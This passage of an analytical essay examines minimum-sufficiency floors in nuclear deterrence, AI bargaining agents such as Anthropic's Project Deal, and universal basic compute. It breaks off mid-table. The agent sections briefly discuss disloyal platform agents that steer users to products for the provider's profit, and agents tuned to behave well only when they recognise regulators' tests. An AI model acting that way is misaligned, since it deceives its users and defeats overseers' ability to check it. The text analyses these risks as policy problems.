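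Fayet (2026), in *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l'épreuve d'un nouvel ordre européen*, notes that the phrase "strict sufficiency" has disappeared from French doctrine. Macron spoke instead of levels strictly consistent with the effectiveness of French deterrence, which Fayet thinks is similar in spirit. Macron also stopped publishing the number of French warheads, as Britain had done in 2021, and gave no figure for the increase. Secrecy may make an attacker more cautious, but it also prevents anyone outside the government from checking whether France still holds only the minimum.

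### China's silos and its shorter reaction time

China still says that it keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum level its security requires, and in November 2025 it reaffirmed its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Its forces have changed more than its stated policy. According to Kristensen and Korda, China now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. The US defence department says that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields, though nobody has shown publicly that those missiles carry nuclear warheads.

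The silos could support minimum deterrence. The three fields have about 320 silos, and an attacker who can't tell which ones are empty has to aim at all of them, which takes about 640 warheads at two per silo. The new missiles could also serve a more ambitious strategy, such as threatening American forces in a war over Taiwan. China's stockpile is still only about a sixth the size of the American one, so we can't tell from the numbers alone which strategy it intends.

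China also appears to be preparing to launch its missiles before incoming ones land. Its satellites can reportedly detect a launch within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. If a state launches its missiles before the attack arrives, most of them survive, so it needs fewer, but it has less time to find out whether the warning is real.

### Treaties that limit the gap

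The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, followed a different rule with each other, negotiating roughly equal limits on their long-range nuclear forces from the 1970s. The last of these treaties, New START, took effect in 2011 and capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Equal ceilings limit the gap between the two forces as long as both sides stay close to them.

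Equal arsenals do not by themselves make either side safe. Suppose two states each have ten missiles in ten silos, each missile carries ten warheads, and each warhead has a 90% chance of destroying a silo. Whoever strikes first can aim two warheads at every silo by launching only two missiles. On average, this destroys 99% of the other side's force and leaves the attacker with 80 warheads, so both states have a strong reason to strike first.

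If each state instead had 100 missiles with one warhead each, a first strike would use up the attacker's whole arsenal and leave the victim with ten missiles. Each side has 100 warheads in both versions, so the difference in safety comes from how the warheads are spread across missiles.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 more directly protected the ability to retaliate, by restricting defences. An amendment in 1974 limited each superpower to 100 interceptors at a single site. This kept penetration rates high for Britain and France as well as for the two superpowers. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002. When Macron explained the French increase, he mentioned Russian and Chinese defences and Golden Dome, a planned American missile shield.

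New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, but in September 2025 it offered to respect the main limits for one more year. President Donald Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, he apparently never responded before the deadline. The Council on Foreign Relations cited reports that the two countries had agreed to keep talking, but judged that both seemed poised to deploy more weapons. They could do so quickly. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the United States, for example, keeps half of its 800 warheads for land-based missiles in storage.

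The New Arab's *New START treaty expires, removing constraints on Russia and US nuclear arms* (2026) reports that Trump wants a new agreement to include China, which refuses to negotiate because it has only a fraction of the warheads that the United States and Russia have. An equal ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads would hardly restrain China, which may have deployed about 34, and would officially permit it to build up to parity. A ceiling low enough to restrain China would require enormous American and Russian cuts.

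### Lieber and Press on disarming strikes

In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press (2017) argue that technology is making it easier to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival can use them. Strategists call attacks on an enemy's weapons counterforce. Lieber and Press accept that neither superpower could have disarmed the other in the last decades of the Cold War, but they deny that nuclear arsenals will always be that secure.

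A state can protect its weapons by hardening them, hiding them or having many of them. Hardening becomes less effective as an attacker's missiles become more accurate. The Belfer Center summary *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. The next table applies these figures to a state with 200 silos, assuming that each warhead succeeds or fails independently.

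| Warheads aimed at each silo | Silos left, 1985 accuracy | Silos left, 2017 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One (200 in total) | 182 | 20 |
| Two (400 in total) | 166 | 2 |

The number of warheads a rival has therefore matters once they are accurate. Doubling the attack would have destroyed less than a tenth of the remaining silos with the accuracy of 1985, but it destroys nine tenths of them with the accuracy of 2017. The claim that a minimum deterrent can ignore the size of the rival's arsenal holds best for weapons that the rival can't find.

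Lieber and Press think that nuclear forces are also becoming harder to hide. American forces had great trouble finding Iraq's mobile missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, but they now have better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors. Even during the Cold War, the US Navy at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Lieber and Press expect the strongest states to keep their forces secure and weaker states to struggle to do so.

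They also warn against cutting arsenals. Suppose a rival can destroy 150 missiles with conventional weapons. A state with 200 missiles would have 50 left after an attack, but if both sides had agreed to cut to 100, it would have none. The treaty would keep the two arsenals equal but leave the state without a minimum deterrent. This example assumes that the treaty doesn't limit conventional weapons, so it also supports treaties that do.

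Critics doubt that any leader would trust such calculations. When Lieber and Press made a similar case in 2006, Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, and Chen Yali objected that Russia might launch on warning, before the American warheads landed. Lieber and Press had assumed in their model that Russia would not react in time. Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter argued in 2016 that China could preserve its ability to retaliate against American cities, and that trying to take it away would add to the pressure to escalate in a crisis.

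The table's numbers support the critics' doubt. Firing two warheads at each of the 200 silos leaves two intact on average, and the chance of destroying them all is only 13%. The attacker would therefore have an 87% chance of losing at least one city, which should deter anyone by Bundy's standard, although by McNamara's the victim would have lost its deterrent. Lieber and Press are convincing about the trend, but whether a floor has failed depends on how few arriving warheads would still deter an attacker, which no experiment can settle.

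The crews of surviving weapons also need an order to fire. According to a Nautilus Institute paper, new technology threatens the communications that carry such orders even more than the weapons themselves. The crew of an undetected submarine may not retaliate if they never learn of the attack, unless their captain already has instructions for that case. British prime ministers give these instructions in letters to submarine captains.

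### What AI adds to the search

Finding a mobile missile is partly a problem of sorting real targets from false alarms. If a satellite system divides a country into a million patches and wrongly flags one in a thousand, each pass produces 1,000 false alarms, more than analysts can check before the missile moves. If AI cuts the error rate to one in 100,000, each pass produces only ten.

The number of warheads needed to destroy a mobile launcher also depends on how quickly the attacker can strike after sighting it. Suppose the launcher can drive 30 km/h in any direction and one warhead destroys everything within an area of 10 square kilometres. If the warheads land 30 minutes after the sighting, the launcher could be anywhere in a circle of about 707 square kilometres, which takes 71 warheads to cover. If faster analysis and closer weapons cut the delay to 10 minutes, eight warheads are enough,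 because the number needed is proportional to the square of the delay. Real launchers mostly stay on roads, which makes the attacker's task easier, but they can also hide in tunnels, which makes it harder.

A disarming strike, like the simulated cyberattack with 32 steps, works only if nearly every part of it succeeds. An attacker with a 90% chance of locating each of ten launchers finds all ten 35% of the time, and raising the chance for each to 99% increases that to 90% of the time.

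In August 2025 Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in *Foreign Affairs* that AI will probably not end nuclear deterrence, because it is hard to track and destroy so many hidden weapons at almost the same moment. Weapons in the ocean are especially hard to find, since water blocks radar and most light, and better software can't recover a signal that no sensor has picked up. AI can also help a state hide its weapons, for example by designing decoys or planning routes that avoid satellites. Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation emphasized such deception in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023).

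Kristensen and Korda (2026) report that AI now contributes to many nuclear command and communication systems. They say most observers assume it does supporting work, such as predicting when equipment needs maintenance, and plays little part in targeting or launch decisions. Governments keep these systems secret, and they would have even more reason to hide a success in tracking submarines. The apparent lack of public evidence that any state can track all of a rival's missile submarines is therefore only limited reassurance for a government that relies on one submarine at sea.

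### Threatening a rival's AI project

Some strategists want to use deterrence to stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead in AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes one such approach, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tries to become dominant through AI, its rivals can sabotage the project. They might begin by spying and covertly interfering with a model's training, move on to cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. The paper argues that the expectation of sabotage would discourage states from trying, and recommends that they make the steps of escalation clear and build data centres far from cities.

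Despite the name, this proposal is close to the opposite of minimum deterrence. A state with hidden submarines can let its rival build as many weapons as it likes, because it can retaliate after an attack, but a state that relies on sabotage has to enforce a limit on the gap. Once the rival is too far ahead, its AI may be able to protect its data centres.

That makes timing very important, and AI progress is hard to see from outside. Satellites can detect a missile launch within minutes, but not a better training method. A government that fears missing its last chance to act has a reason to strike early, perhaps at a project that was never meant to achieve dominance. Sabotage is a more credible threat than nuclear retaliation because it kills fewer people, but it may only delay a project whose researchers still know how to continue.

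Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that a nuclear deterrent could also limit what the winner of an AI race can do. This follows from the formula, because a state with far better AI can still lose its cities unless it uses that AI to lower the survival or penetration rate of the other side's weapons.

### What citizens can't copy

No private person has anything like a hidden submarine, and nobody should want everyone to have one. Suppose each of a million people had a weapon that could destroy a city, and each had a one in a million chance of using it in a given year. The chance of at least one being used that year would be 63%. Even among states, only nine have this floor, and nearly all the others have committed under the Non-Proliferation Treaty to do without nuclear weapons. Because each additional holder makes this floor more dangerous, a society can't guarantee it to everyone.

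Citizens can retaliate together in less destructive ways. Workers who can shut down a port have some protection against its owner, and they don't necessarily lose it if the owner gets richer. But if the owner installs cranes that run without them, a strike no longer costs him much. A rival's technology can remove this protection, as it can a nuclear deterrent, even if the number of workers or weapons stays the same.

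The nuclear guarantee also protects one population by threatening another. McNamara measured "enough" by how many Soviet citizens would die, though almost none of them had any part in deciding whether to attack. On Shue's theory, those people have the same basic right to security as anyone else.

Deterrence can fail. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm. Nobody knows the annual chance of nuclear war, but if it is 1%, the chance over 50 years is about 40%, and if it is 0.1%, the chance is about 5%. A government can't repair the floor that minimum deterrence provides after it fails, whereas it can raise a school's budget the year after the school falls below an adequate standard.

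The threat is also out of proportion to most disputes. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 although Britain had nuclear weapons and Argentina had none. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that Kristensen and Korda believe have nuclear missions, and both sides took care to keep the fighting conventional. The same year Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, used drones to damage several of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers. In each case the attacker judged, correctly, that the other side would not start a nuclear war over a limited loss.

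A stronger rival can exploit this by taking a little at a time, so that no single step justifies retaliation. To counter these smaller threats, a country needs conventional forces that can match the rival's in a fight, so the size of the rival's forces matters again. Macron therefore called for better early warning, air defence and long-range conventional missiles, and said that Europe is badly short of them. Fayet adds that France is not developing a land-launched long-range conventional missile, because the government has not chosen between two competing designs.

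## Personal AI agents: bargaining against a better agent

A person in dispute with an insurer or a landlord has no deterrent, so she has to argue, complain or bargain, usually against one of Galanter's repeat players. Several writers think everyone should have a personal AI agent, which is an AI system that negotiates, files or transacts on behalf of one person.

### Who wants everyone to have an agent

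Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* starts from the economist Ronald Coase's idea that people could settle many conflicts through private deals if bargaining were cheap and easy. If diesel fumes harm a child with asthma, her parents can't negotiate with every firm whose lorries use their street. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, thinks AI agents could do it almost instantly. To include people on low incomes, he suggests that governments or charities provide baseline agents, much as public defenders represent people who can't afford a lawyer. He also mentions vouchers and a "right to an agent". Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, similarly imagines agents as people's faithful representatives.

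In *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, Lazar and Cuéllar (2025) want agents to protect citizens as well as bargain for them. An agent could hide someone's online activity from companies that track her, or advise her when a richer opponent sues her to keep her quiet. They accept that people who spend more on computing may get even more capable agents, but answer that democratic empowerment needs only "widely available, sufficiently powerful tools".

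*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) defines its title term as the differences in power and outcomes that may arise when people have unequal access to agents, or agents of unequal quality or number. Sharp and colleagues consider universal basic agency one promising response. It treats an agent as what Rawls called a primary good, something people need whatever their aims in life. Everyone would have a claim to an agent good enough to be effective, even if others had stronger agents or more of them. The paper leaves open how good an agent must be to be effective.

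All these writers propose a floor, but whether a floor can be enough depends on the task. An agent that finds out which benefits its user qualifies for is just as useful if her neighbour has a better agent. Haggling is different because whatever one side gains on the price, the other loses.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market the company ran in December 2025 for 69 of its employees in San Francisco, each with a budget of $100. Claude models first interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. The participants' agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting anyone.

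Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Without random assignment, people with more desirable goods might have chosen the better agent. Participants learned about the different models only after they had answered a survey. They then exchanged the goods their agents had traded in one of the all-Opus markets, where 186 deals totaled just over $4,000.

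| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more with Opus than with Haiku |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher with Opus |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower with Opus |
| Average price, Opus seller and Haiku buyer | $24.18 |
| Average price, Opus seller and Opus buyer | $18.63 |
| Average fairness rating (the midpoint is 4) | 4.05 for Opus, 4.06 for Haiku |

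The average price was $20.05, so having the better agent was worth about an eighth of that to a buyer or a seller. In one case, a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, while an Opus agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65.

The $5.55 gap between the two average prices probably overstates what a buyer lost by having a Haiku agent, because the two groups of deals may have involved different items. When Anthropic compared prices for the same item, the buyer's loss was less than half as large. Even that estimate may be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities.

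The estimates also imply that the two sides' advantages from a better agent almost cancel. If buyer and seller both switch from Haiku to Opus, the price rises by only 23 cents. Agent quality is therefore a positional good in its effect on price, because a buyer with Haiku pays more when the seller has a better agent but would pay a normal price if the seller had Haiku too.

The extra deals may also be positional. Opus agents might have reached buyers before Haiku agents did, instead of creating trades that nobody would otherwise have made. Giving everyone the better agent did not obviously increase trade. The all-Opus market in which people actually exchanged the goods had 186 deals, while the other three markets averaged 199, and two of those included Haiku agents.

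### Losing without noticing

Participants rated deals made by Haiku agents as fair as those made by Opus agents. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because one end of the scale meant unfair to one party and the other end meant unfair to the other party. Deals that were unfair in opposite directions would also average near the midpoint of 4.

Participants also ranked the bundles of goods their agents had bought and sold in the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. Chance would be an unlikely explanation only if at least 20 had preferred Opus. Anthropic concludes that people with worse agents might not realise they are worse off. The survey supports that possibility but can't show how common it would be.

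People with a weaker agent also had no easy way to compensate for it. Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, but this had no statistically significant effect on what they paid as buyers, or on what they received as sellers once Anthropic adjusted for their higher asking prices. Anthropic notes that other researchers have found that instructions do affect how well agents perform.

### The cost of the gap and the value of the floor

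The participants were volunteers employed by the company that made the agents, and they traded small items with colleagues. Nobody lost money by having Haiku, because only deals from an all-Opus market took effect. An insurer's agent in a dispute over a large claim would have more reason to exploit a weakness.

The experiment also had no market in which people traded for themselves, so it measured how much people lose by having a worse agent than others, but not how much a basic agent is worth to someone who would otherwise have none. The next table uses invented numbers to show why the two can differ. In it, a woman could make up to ten deals a year, each with $100 of gains to divide between her and the other party.

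| Who has an agent | Deals she makes | Her share of the gains | Her total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 | 50% | $100 |
| Everyone has a basic one | 8 | 50% | $400 |
| She has a basic one, others a better one | 8 | 40% | $320 |
| She has a basic one, others a far better one | 8 | 10% | $80 |
| She has none, others a far better one | 2 | 5% | $10 |

If others have a somewhat better agent, the gap costs her $80, but she is still much better off than when nobody had an agent. If others have a far better agent, her basic one still earns her $70 more than having none, but she is worse off than when nobody had an agent. Defenders of universal basic agency can therefore be right that the floor is valuable even when people with only that floor have less than they used to.

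The finding that 46% of participants said they would pay for such a service is weak evidence that an agent is worth having. Part of its value is the time it saves. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a paper on the economics of AI agents, assumes that users weigh the quality of decisions against the effort they avoid. On that assumption, someone might reasonably keep an agent that gets slightly worse prices than she could get herself.

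### Do losses shrink as the weaker agent improves?

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had agents bargain in simulated sales of real products such as electronics, vehicles and houses. The seller's agent knew the wholesale price and the buyer's agent had a budget. In the baseline deals, both sides used DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators they tested. The researchers then gave one side a weaker model.

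| Weaker model | Extra paid as buyer | Revenue lost as seller | How often it exceeded the buyer's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 2% | 14% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | about 2% | 8% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1% | 7% | 5% |

Against the same strong opponent, Qwen2.5-14B lost about half as much as GPT-3.5, so improving the weaker agent reduced the loss but did not eliminate it. The price comparisons cover only 39 negotiations that ended in a deal whichever models took part, and all these models are now old.

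The seller's model mattered much more than the buyer's. Changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. If this holds elsewhere, a freelancer who negotiates her fees will lose more money by using a weak agent than someone who mostly shops. Project Deal found nearly equal effects for buyers and sellers, perhaps because second-hand goods have no retail price to start from.

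An agent that spends money its user doesn't have is inadequate, however weak the seller's agent is. Some buyers' agents also revealed a generous budget when the seller asked, and then paid more than the retail price. A government could set a fixed standard for such errors, such as requiring agents to almost never exceed their budgets. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded its budget in about 2% of cases and GPT-4o-mini in 0.4%, though GPT-4o-mini closed fewer deals than most of the other models.

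Other experiments suggest that a generally stronger model does not always win. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, found that a more capable buyer does not necessarily gain more, and that capability leads to more balanced outcomes. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), where agents bargained over a house, the small model GPT-4.1-nano often captured all the available gains as a seller, while GPT-4o-mini did poorly even when the situation favoured it. A government that chose its guaranteed agent by general test scores might therefore choose a poor negotiator.

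None of these experiments tracked how the gap between agents changes over time. Suppose users lose 2% of the price for each generation their agent is behind. With a public agent that always stays one generation behind, they lose 2% every year, however much the agent improves. If the government buys the agent once and never replaces it, the loss reaches 10% after five generations.

A good alternative limits how much the user can lose. If another shop sells the same bicycle for $65, a competent agent won't pay $66, whatever agent the seller has. Once an agent can compare prices and refuse a bad offer, a stronger opponent can gain little more from it. A fixed standard of agent quality can therefore remain enough in a competitive market.

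It is less likely to be enough when the user has no alternative. *LLM Rationalis?* includes a buyer with new children, a cramped apartment and no other house in view. A better agent might hide his desperation but can't find him another house. Someone who disputes a claim with her insurer is in a similar position, because no other insurer will pay for last month's flood. The agent's skill and the gap between the two sides' agents matter most in such cases.

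### When the other side has more agents

A company can also run thousands of agents at once. If each agent has a 10% chance of finding a loophole in a contract, the chance that at least one finds it is 65% with ten agents searching independently and more than 99% with fifty. Sharp and colleagues note that the benefit is much smaller when the agents are very similar, because they repeat each other's work. Several limited agents can sometimes outperform one advanced agent, so a company might gain an advantage without having a better model.

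The number of agents matters especially for complaints and public consultations, where agents compete for officials' attention. If 10,000 residents each send one objection to a new factory and the developer's agents send 90,000 letters of support, the objections make up only a tenth of the letters. Giving each resident a better agent wouldn't change that. The planning office could verify who is writing and accept one letter per person, which would protect the residents however many agents the developer runs.

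Krier emphasises a remedy the residents can use themselves. Their agents could form a coalition almost instantly and demand a single price for accepting the pollution. This would remove much of the work that usually stops people from organising, and the factory's owners would have to bargain with 10,000 people at once. But a coalition needs something to withhold. If the factory already has a legal right to pollute, its owners can ignore the residents' price.

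Lazar and Cuéllar add that people shouldn't delegate all their political activity. If agents speak for a minority that other citizens have excluded, its members still don't take part themselves. An agent can help someone write to the council, but it can't replace her in a debate meant to change the participants' minds.

### Making the better agent matter less

A society could limit the gap by capping the power of the agents people may use. Sharp and colleagues warn that caps could hold back innovation. Several other measures leave the agents unequal but reduce what the better one can win.

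**Default terms.** The law can settle some terms before bargaining starts. Krier points out that a poor farmer might sell a rich factory the right to pollute at a low price because he needs cash. He would still be poor if he had an equally good agent. He is better off if the law gives him a right to clean air that the factory must buy than if he has to pay the factory to stop, and Krier regards this choice of starting rights as a constitutional one. The law can also make some terms compulsory. EU law gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases, which would give a second agent time to check the first one's deal. If a shop had to charge everyone the price on the label, a better agent could not negotiate a different one.

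**Disclosure.** Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, propose credentials that show what an agent can do and who is responsible for it. Users could then set their own gap limits by telling their agents to deal only with agents of equal capability. If enough buyers did so, sellers would have a reason to use weaker agents. Disclosure would have helped in a market like Project Deal, where people did not know which model they were facing. But it doesn't help someone who has to deal with a particular insurer or tax office. The experiments on bargaining also suggest capability may be hard to rate.

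**A neutral go-between.** *AI Mediators* (2026) argues that society should influence how people design their agents, to promote fairness and efficiency, and applies this to automated bargaining. One simple way to do this is to have a neutral program ask both sides for their limits in private and split the difference. If the seller would accept $40 and the buyer would pay $60, the price is $50. Neither agent can talk the other down, but an agent that guesses the other side's limit well can still gain by lying about its own. If the seller's agent claims a limit of $54, the price rises to $57. If both agents lie, and the seller's claims $55 while the buyer's claims $45, they miss a deal that both sides wanted.

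### Whose side the agent is on

All these comparisons assume that an agent works for its user. Kapoor and colleagues expect that, by default, many will not. A platform agent is designed to serve the company that controls it, such as a search engine or online shop, and might favour that company's products or those of advertisers. The alternative, which they call an agent advocate, acts only for the user.

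An agent's loyalty can matter more than its skill. Suppose a strong agent steers its user to a kettle that costs $12 more than an equally good model, because the maker pays the agent's owner, but gets her $5 off. She would do better with a weaker agent that finds the cheaper kettle and pays full price. Making the disloyal agent more capable might only make it better at steering her.

A duty of loyalty would require an agent's provider to put the user's interests before its own, much as a lawyer must with a client. This duty works well as a floor because whether an agent takes money from the seller does not depend on how good other people's agents are, so the standard can stay the same as the gap between agents grows. The duty would stop an agent from helping the other side, though a loyal agent can still lose to a better one.

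Krier relies mainly on competition to keep agents loyal to their users. He expects users to identify bad agents quickly and abandon them, because switching will be very easy. Project Deal gives some reason for doubt, since participants did not clearly notice when a weaker agent got them worse prices, and a company that profits from steering users would try to hide it. Kapoor and colleagues also expect switching to be hard, because an agent that has learned about its user for years will serve her better than a new one. Rules that let people take their data to another provider would make switching easier, but wouldn't help them recognize a bad agent.

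*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) warns that people with more resources might come to dominate others through their agents. It also argues that agents could greatly reduce online platforms' power over their users. That benefit depends on the agents being loyal to their users, because a platform's own agent would give the platform even more control.

Nobody can yet guarantee by technical means that an agent will be loyal to its user. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that this problem is far from solved, and that a company which starts by serving users may later stop doing so. They propose credentials that certify an agent's duty to its user, and clearinghouses that check transactions for fraud, collusion and manipulation. They also want capable open models, which would make users less dependent on one company's promises.

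A regulator could enforce part of the duty without seeing inside the model. It could ask each provider's agent to buy the same hundred products and compare the choices with the best offers available. If one agent kept choosing products whose makers paid its provider, the regulator would have evidence no single customer could collect. The tests would have to look like ordinary purchases, since a provider that recognised them could make its agent behave well only during the tests.

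## Universal basic compute: a guaranteed share of AI capacity

A loyal agent still needs computing power, and someone who can pay for more of it can run several agents at once or have one agent check more offers. Universal basic compute is a proposal to guarantee everyone a share of AI "compute", meaning processing time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. People could use their share, sell it or give it away.

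### From a slice of GPT-7 to collective ownership

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested universal basic compute on the *All-In* podcast in May 2024. In the transcript in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*, he wonders whether the future "looks something more like Universal Basic Compute than Universal Basic Income". Everybody would get a share of the compute of GPT-7, a model OpenAI had not built. They could use their share, resell it or donate it to cancer research. Altman had already backed a basic income trial that paid more than 3,000 people between $50 and $1,000 a month, according to TechSpot. Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income* reports that he preferred compute because its holders would own part of the productivity.

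In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, Altman wrote that the balance of power between capital and labour could "easily get messed up". He said OpenAI was open to giving everyone on Earth a "compute budget", but that making AI cheaper might have the same effect. Fortune (2026) reported that by March 2026 he was describing intelligence as a utility that companies would sell like water or electricity.

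In an interview on 30 April 2026, Sam Altman said he believed less in basic income than he once had, according to Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*. He instead wanted "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else", as Weeks quotes him in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*.

A low price doesn't guarantee access to compute, because the seller can raise it. A fixed quantity of compute, a percentage of all compute or a stake in AI companies could each be guaranteed, but they lose value at very different rates as the largest users grow.

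### The Right to AI

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) presents twenty policy ideas, which it calls "early and exploratory". One is a Right to AI, which OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* summarises as treating access to AI as essential infrastructure, with affordable, widespread availability and training. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Backs 32-Hour Workweeks and Portable Benefits in New Policy Paper* reports that the paper lists schools, workers, small businesses and underserved communities among those who should have affordable access.

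Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of policy, described an earlier version in *To get AI right, it should be a right*. He proposed a strong baseline of free, useful tools for everyone, but not "unmediated access to the most advanced frontier systems". He also wanted the AI available to people to keep improving, so his floor would rise over time, but he did not say how closely it should follow the best models.

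OpenAI makes the sufficiency claim directly in its 2026 paper. It says that people's chance to take part in an economy built on AI "should not depend on access to the most powerful models", in a passage quoted in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. According to OpenAI, people need AI that is useful and affordable, protects their privacy and expands what they can do. In the same passage, OpenAI says that AI should give people everywhere "real influence at work, in markets, and through democratic processes".

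*Position: The Right to AI* (2025) defines the right to AI differently from OpenAI, as an entitlement to shape, critique and govern AI infrastructure. Under OpenAI's version, someone could have excellent AI but no say over what that AI refuses to do.

### Is ordinary AI enough?

Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, compare AI with the arrival of electricity in a rural American town in the 1920s. The comparison suits a guaranteed minimum, because a lamp lights a kitchen equally well however much power the factory down the road uses. Several of their examples of what AI can do, such as helping someone learn a new skill or care for an ageing parent, likewise don't depend on how much AI others have. A patient who only wants to understand a medical bill needs a model that explains it correctly. If she disputes the bill, whether her model is good enough may depend on how good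 the hospital's model is.

Influence in markets and politics is largely positional, so the two goals in the passage from the 2026 paper can conflict. People can participate without the most powerful models, but how much influence they gain depends partly on who has those models. In Project Deal, for example, people with weaker agents got worse prices.

OpenAI's later documents partly accept this. *The Participation Economy* (2026) warns that if only the largest institutions can afford the most capable agents, AI could compound their advantages. It also reports a growing gap among OpenAI's business customers. In January the top tenth of firms by AI usage generated 2.6 times as many output tokens (the small units of text that models produce) per active user as the median firms, and by June they generated 8.3 times as many.

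That increase doesn't show that the top firms became three times as powerful relative to the others. OpenAI picks the top tenth again each month, and a firm can waste tokens. OpenAI also sells tokens, so it has an interest in persuading governments that people need more of them. But it attributes the gap to training, tools and redesigned work as well as to access to models. If that is right, giving every firm the same model would leave much of the gap in place.

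In a submission to the White House's science office, OpenAI recommended a "National Frontier AI Access Allocation" to give researchers more than ordinary AI. The request is sensible because a laboratory with last year's model may lose a race to one with this year's, but the same argument applies to a small software company and its competitors.

The AI Corner's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman finally talked. 10 things matter* quotes Altman imagining a world where everybody feels ten times richer and perhaps ten people who amass a lot of compute become trillionaires. "So the floor comes way up, but inequality gets worse," he said. A sufficientarian could welcome that world if people wanted only the goods that money buys, but the trillionaires could also fund campaigns, lawyers and agents on a scale nobody else could match.

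### What governments provide now

Public programmes are much smaller than these proposals and mostly serve researchers and companies. The table gives the sizes of three of them in 2025. The last column compares them with the world's stock of AI chips, counting each chip in the programmes as one Nvidia H100. The world's stock exceeded the equivalent of 15 million H100s in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

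| Programme | Chips | Main users | Share of the world's stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,448 | Researchers | 0.04% |
| JUPITER, a European supercomputer in Germany | about 24,000 | Researchers and companies | 0.16% |
| IndiaAI Mission | about 38,000 | Start-ups, researchers, public bodies | 0.25% |

India's programme pays part of the rent on machines that private companies own. In the United States, a pilot called the National AI Research Resource has given research projects time on public and private machines since 2024. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that included CalCompute, a public computing cluster for start-ups, researchers and community groups. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, notes that OpenAI opposed the bill, though it may have objected to other parts, such as the safety rules.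 The governor vetoed the bill, but a 2025 law set up a group to plan the cluster.

If the three programmes in the table divided their chip time equally among everyone on Earth, each person would get less than a second a day on one chip. If the whole world's stock were divided equally, about 550 people would share each H100, and each person would get about two and a half minutes a day. If a chip generates 1,000 words a second when it serves many users at once, that share comes to about 158,000 words a day, which is more than most people could read but little for a team of agents that works around the clock.

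Nobody could hand out the whole stock of compute, because hospitals, companies and governments also use it. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues, 2025) describes a tension between widening access to AI and the limited energy, networks and computing power it needs. Until companies build more, guaranteeing compute to one person leaves less for somebody else.

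### A fixed slice or a fixed share

A fixed slice is a set quantity of compute, such as an hour a week on a particular chip, while a fixed share is a percentage of all compute. If total compute triples each year, a fixed slice falls to 1/27 of its original share of the total in three years.

Measured growth has been slightly faster. Epoch AI, an AI research organisation, estimates that total available computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. At that rate, a slice falls to about 1/36 of its original share in three years. Growth may be slowing. The compute of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly six in 2023. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total stock will eventually grow at about the same rate, and a slice would then fall to about 1/16 of its share in three years.

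The person with the slice may still be able to do far more than before. Altman wrote in *Three Observations* that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. Part of that fall comes from cheaper chips, which don't help someone whose slice is a fixed number of chip hours. The second column of the table is therefore an upper limit. The last column assumes a contest with r = 1 against a rival who starts with an equal slice but whose compute grows 3.3-fold every year.

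| Year | Work the slice can do, at most | Its share of world compute, compared with year 0 | Chance against the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 50% |
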